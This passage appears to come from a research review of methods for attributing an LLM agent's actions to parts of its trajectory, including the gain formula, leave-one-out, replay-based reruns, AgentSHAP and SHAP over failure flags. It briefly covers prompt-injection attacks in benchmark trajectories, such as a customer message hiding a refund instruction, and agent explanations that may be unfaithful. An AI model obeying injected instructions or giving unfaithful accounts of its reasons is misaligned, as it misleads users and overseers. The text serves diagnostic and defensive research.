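The results are plausible, and some would be useful to a developer. For example, the agent that wrote the manual claimed to have used alternative sources, while the scores pointed to the user's description. But a text search would also do well on several of these tasks. The highest-scoring sentences for "Belarus" contained "Belarusian", and the answers about the memo repeated a code and a place name from the file.

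To compare methods for scoring sentences, Qian and colleagues asked five people to mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and kept those that all five had marked. A method succeeded if one of its top $k$ sentences was among them:

| Method | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop plus Hold | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Deleting one sentence at a time | 0.833 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
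| ContextCite | 0.833 | 0.944 | 0.944 |

A gradient method also reached 1.000 for the top three and the top five, but it ran out of memory on the longer trajectories, and the figures exclude those. The differences in the table are small. Scores of 0.944 and 0.833, for example, match 17 and 15 successes out of 18. Readers of a transcript can judge which sentences plausibly led to an action, but they cannot see which ones the model used. The comparison also starts from components the first stage had already selected, so it does not test the gain formula.

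### The agent's own words

The gain formula may give the agent's own text too much credit. Suppose a customer asks about a late parcel and the agent issues a refund. The log-probability of the refund is −12 at first. It rises to −11 when the agent reads a memory that refunds earned high ratings, and to −2 when the agent writes "I will issue a refund". The gains are

$$g_{\text{memory}}=-11-(-12)=1,\qquad g_{\text{sentence}}=-2-(-11)=9$$

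The memory makes the refund about 2.7 times as likely, and the sentence makes it about 8,100 times as likely (both numbers are invented). But the memory may be why the agent wrote the sentence. This problem is an inference from the formula, not a result that Qian and colleagues report.

The memory's gain is small because the formula measures how likely the refund is as the next piece of text at that point. An agent that normally writes down its reasoning first would rarely issue a refund straight after reading a memory, even if it were about to decide on one.

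The ranking changes if the calculation includes everything the agent might write between the memory and the refund. Suppose the agent issues a refund in 5% of runs with a neutral memory and in 80% with the real one. The real memory's gain over the neutral one is then $\ln(0.80/0.05)\approx 2.8$. Once the agent has written the sentence, the refund is almost certain, which adds at most $\ln(1/0.80)\approx 0.2$, so the memory now ranks first.

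Explaining the difference between two actions, such as a refund and a status update, would not solve the problem, because the sentence supports the refund specifically and would keep its high attribution score.

This problem differs from the image recovery that Nie and colleagues proved for guided backpropagation. The gains are computed from the model's own probabilities, so the formula doesn't make them independent of the weights. The agent's sentence is also a real cause of the refund, since the agent would probably have acted differently after writing something else. The mistake is to assume that the score shows where the decision originated. The two problems could still look alike in practice, because almost any competent language model would assign a high probability to a refund after "I will issue a refund". Different models might then give the same transcript nearly the same scores,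 even if they issue refunds for different reasons.

Two of the seven trajectories in the table fit this pattern. In one, the user reported a knee injury, but the agent's reply to that report scored highest. In the other, the agent's memory update scored higher than the user's news of the rain. Neither case is proof. The memory update, for instance, set the risk level that the agent was instructed to act on, so it may have affected the decision. The pattern does not hold in the chair example, where the user's report scored higher than the agent's later reasoning about it.

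### A larger test of the same formula

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the gain formula on 1,349 trajectories from three collections of agent tasks, many of which included attacks. Each trajectory is labeled with the component that mainly caused the action. The paper compared the formula with leave-one-out, which deletes one component and measures the fall in the action's average log-probability per token.

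Their counts also make it possible to calculate a baseline that uses no model. The labelled cause came immediately before the action in 511 of the trajectories, so a rule that always picks the last component would be right in 37.9% of cases:

| | Gain formula | Leave-one-out | Always the last component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task actions | 62.1% | 37.2% | 28.6% |
| Unsafe actions | 34.1% | 54.1% | 35.6% |
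| Refusals for safety reasons | 15.4% | 69.7% | 50.1% |
| All | 36.9% | 53.7% | 37.9% |

Overall, the gain formula did slightly worse than this rule. It did much better on ordinary tasks, but the cause there is usually the user's request, so a rule that always picks the request might also do well.

Leave-one-out's lead comes from the easy cases, where the cause came immediately before the action. In those cases it was right about 92% of the time, compared with 45% for the gain formula. When at least one other component came in between, leave-one-out was right about 30% of the time and the gain formula about 32%. Deleting an early event has little effect if the later text that it helped the agent produce is still there.

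Some of the unsafe trajectories also have labels for the attack chain, the steps that spread an attacker's influence through the trajectory, and the execution chain, the steps in which the agent carries out the harmful action. In the three collections, leave-one-out placed an average of 64% to 90% of the execution steps among its top three components, but only 21% to 29% of the attack steps. One would expect this from a method that mainly detects what directly precedes an action. The gain formula showed no such consistent pattern.

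The labels limit what these results can show because they come from reading the transcripts rather than rerunning the agents. Language models helped produce the labels, and people reviewed them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some trajectories allow other plausible explanations. Their benchmark also treats a tool call and its result as one component, so it cannot separate what the agent wrote from what the tool returned.

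### Replacing the memory and rerunning the agent

In the refund example, a developer can separate the two explanations by replacing the memory with a neutral one, deleting everything the agent wrote after it, and letting the agent continue. Because the agent's output varies, this takes many runs. The invented results below show how two agents with the same gains of 1 and 9 could differ:

| | Refunds in 100 runs, real memory | Refunds in 100 runs, neutral memory |
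|---|---|---|
| The memory caused the decision | 80 | 5 |
| The memory did not matter | 80 | 78 |

Another condition replaces the memory but keeps the sentence "I will issue a refund". If the agent still issues the refund, the memory had little effect on the decision except through that sentence.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) provides software for experiments of this kind. The software can replace a tool result, edit the history, force an action, resample a step from the same model, or switch to another model from a chosen step onward. It then runs the agent forward many times and measures how often the bad outcome occurs.

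Redrawing a step also redraws everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which redrawing still has a statistically clear effect on the outcome. In the refund example, this rule, like the gain formula, would probably select the agent's sentence. In Shah's own example, a customer message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund, and the software selects the step where the agent decided to obey. That step is a good indication of when the agent could last have changed course, but to find out whether the message caused the decision, the developer has to change the message itself.

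The software can also compute Shapley values when several steps jointly cause a failure. In a simulated process that went wrong only if two steps both failed, those steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step scored about zero. The scores summed to 0.909, compared with an exact answer of 0.91. The calculation therefore works when the causes are known, but these checks used simulated processes, not language models.

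Several other methods edit an event and rerun the agent. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes three of them alongside Shah's. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) corrects a hallucinated step in a scientific agent's work and resumes from there to see whether the final answer would have been right. Rerunning takes more compute than scoring a fixed transcript, and it is unsafe if the agent's tools take irreversible actions, such as sending money.

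### Scoring the tools

Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, also reruns the agent, but scores the tools available to it instead of the events in a trajectory. The method runs the agent with different subsets of its tools and compares each response with the one it gave when it had all of them. The value of a subset $T'$ is the similarity of the two responses,

$$v(T')=\text{sim}\big(\text{response with } T',\ \text{response with all tools}\big)$$

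where the similarity is the cosine between text embeddings. Each tool's score is its Shapley value.

The Shapley value handles tools that can replace each other. Suppose an agent has two search tools, and either one is enough to produce the same answer. The similarity is 0.2 with no tools and 1 with one or both. Removing either tool alone doesn't change the similarity, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the tools could be added, so each gets $(0.8+0)/2=0.4$.

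Eight tools have 256 subsets, and the method tries about 130 of them. Horovicz tested it with GPT-4o-mini on arithmetic, share prices and questions for Wikipedia. The scores were stable, with an average cosine similarity of 0.945 between repeated runs. Removing the highest-scoring tool lowered the similarity to the original response by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. When Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, such as one for playing music, the expected tool scored 0.53 on average and the irrelevant ones 0.07. The expected tool came first for six of seven prompts.

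Rerunning the agent lets a tool's effects pass through everything the agent writes later, which avoids the problem in the refund example. The tests are less convincing, partly because the removal test nearly repeats the calculation, which already includes the effect of removing each tool. The expected tool is also obvious from the prompt. For example, one prompt asks the agent to calculate (5+6)*3, and one of the tools is a calculator. A ranking of the tools by how well their names and descriptions match the prompt might do just as well, but Horovicz did not include one.

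Harder prompts would distinguish a faithful score from word matching. If an agent has a calculator but does the sum itself, ranking tools by matching words would still put the calculator first, while a faithful score for it should be close to zero. The similarity measure would also need a control, because the agent may word its answer differently each time. Comparing two runs with all the tools would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

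### Explaining a summary of the trajectory

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Features to Actions* that attribution cannot reliably diagnose why a particular agent's run failed. They first applied attribution to classifiers that decide whether a job advertisement is for an IT position. When the text changed slightly, the attribution scores were fairly stable for a simple linear classifier (rank correlation 0.86) and less stable for a small neural network (0.61).

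They then studied an agent based on o4-mini that handled 50 airline customer-service tasks. GPT-5 read each transcript and flagged six kinds of problem, such as using a tool wrongly or losing track of the state of a booking. They trained a logistic regression to predict success from the six flags and used SHAP to explain the regression. The average absolute SHAP scores were 0.473 for departing from the user's intent, 0.422 for losing track of the state and 0.415 for using tools wrongly. The other three were at most 0.122.

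These scores explain the regression, not the agent. For a logistic regression, the usual SHAP score of flag $r$ in one run is

$$\phi_r=w_r\,(f_r-\bar f_r)$$

where $f_r$ is 1 if GPT-5 raised the flag and 0 if not, $\bar f_r$ is its average over the runs and $w_r$ is the regression's weight. The agent's model does not appear in the formula. Two agents with the same flags and outcomes would get the same scores, even if they failed for different reasons. The poor result is therefore no evidence against methods that score the events in a trajectory using the agent's own model.

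The absolute values also omit the sign. GPT-5 flagged wrong tool use, which ranked third in importance, in 45% of successful runs and 32% of failed ones. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the flag captures minor errors that the agent can recover from.

They prefer to use the flags directly. The agent lost track of the state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, and it succeeded in 37.5% of runs with this flag and 73.5% of runs without it. These percentages match 19 failures and 31 successes, although the paper's summary of the runs gives 22 and 28. The number of runs is small either way, but a flag that points to a wrong booking date can help a developer more than an average score.

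The flags depend only on the transcript, so they have the form $g(x)$. This is a problem when explaining why the model chose the wrong date, but not when identifying what went wrong, because the date is in the transcript. Finding the decisive step from the transcript alone is also difficult. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% for language models that tried to name the step responsible for a failure.

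### Stated reasons

An agent can also explain its action in words, and that explanation may only restate the visible context. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that such explanations are often convincing but may not be faithful. They note that a language model may ignore its input and rely on what it learned in training, and can keep predicting a sentiment after every emotional word has been removed from the text. Their opinion paper does not test whether stated reasons restate the context. A simple control would be to give a different model the transcript without the stated reason and ask it why the agent acted as it did. If the two explanations match, the agent's explanation adds nothing that an outside reader could not infer from the transcript.

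*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) grades verbal explanations more strictly, by comparing language models' answers about a decision-making policy's behaviour with exact results computed from a mathematical model of the environment. This can expose a false statement about the environment, but a true statement may still not be the reason for the policy's action.

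### The missing experiment

No study seems to have applied random weights, a swapped model or a word-overlap baseline to explanations of language-model agents, so it is untested whether these explanations mostly reflect the surface of the transcript. Huber and colleagues' randomization results come from networks that play Atari games.

Random weights would be a weak test of the gain formula. A language model with random weights gives the action a tiny probability whatever the input, so all the gains would be close to zero and the method would pass easily. Having another trained model score the same transcript would be more informative. But similar scores would not prove a failure, because two models can have the same reasons, so the experimenter needs models whose reasons are known to differ.

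For example, an experimenter could fine-tune two copies of one model. Copy A learns to issue a refund when its memory reports that refunds earned high ratings, and copy B when a delivery is more than ten days late. Both then read the same transcript, in which both conditions hold:

| Component | Words shared with the refund action | Correct score for copy A | Correct score for copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
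| The customer asks where the parcel is | None | Low | Low |
| Memory: "Refunds earned high ratings" | "Refunds" | High | Low |
| Tool result: "Delivery is 12 days late" | None | Low | High |
| Agent: "I will issue a refund" | "issue", "refund" | High | High |

Before computing any scores, the experimenter would confirm the planted causes by replacing the memory or the delivery date and rerunning each copy. Replacing the memory should stop the refunds only in copy A, and replacing the date should stop them only in copy B.

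A method is judged by how often it scores the memory above the tool result for copy A, and the tool result above the memory for copy B. Any explanation that depends only on the transcript, whether it uses shared words, position or rarity, ranks the two the same way for both copies, so it is right exactly half the time. A method has to do clearly better than 50% over many transcripts to show that its scores reflect the model's reasons. In half of the transcripts, the word "refund" should appear in the tool result but not in the memory, so that the experimenter can see whether shared words pull the scores towards the wrong component.

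The experimenter should also run the test with and without the agent's sentence. The gain formula scores the memory and the tool result before the sentence appears, so removing the sentence would not change their scores. Leave-one-out scores them with the sentence in place, and might distinguish the two copies only when the sentence is removed.
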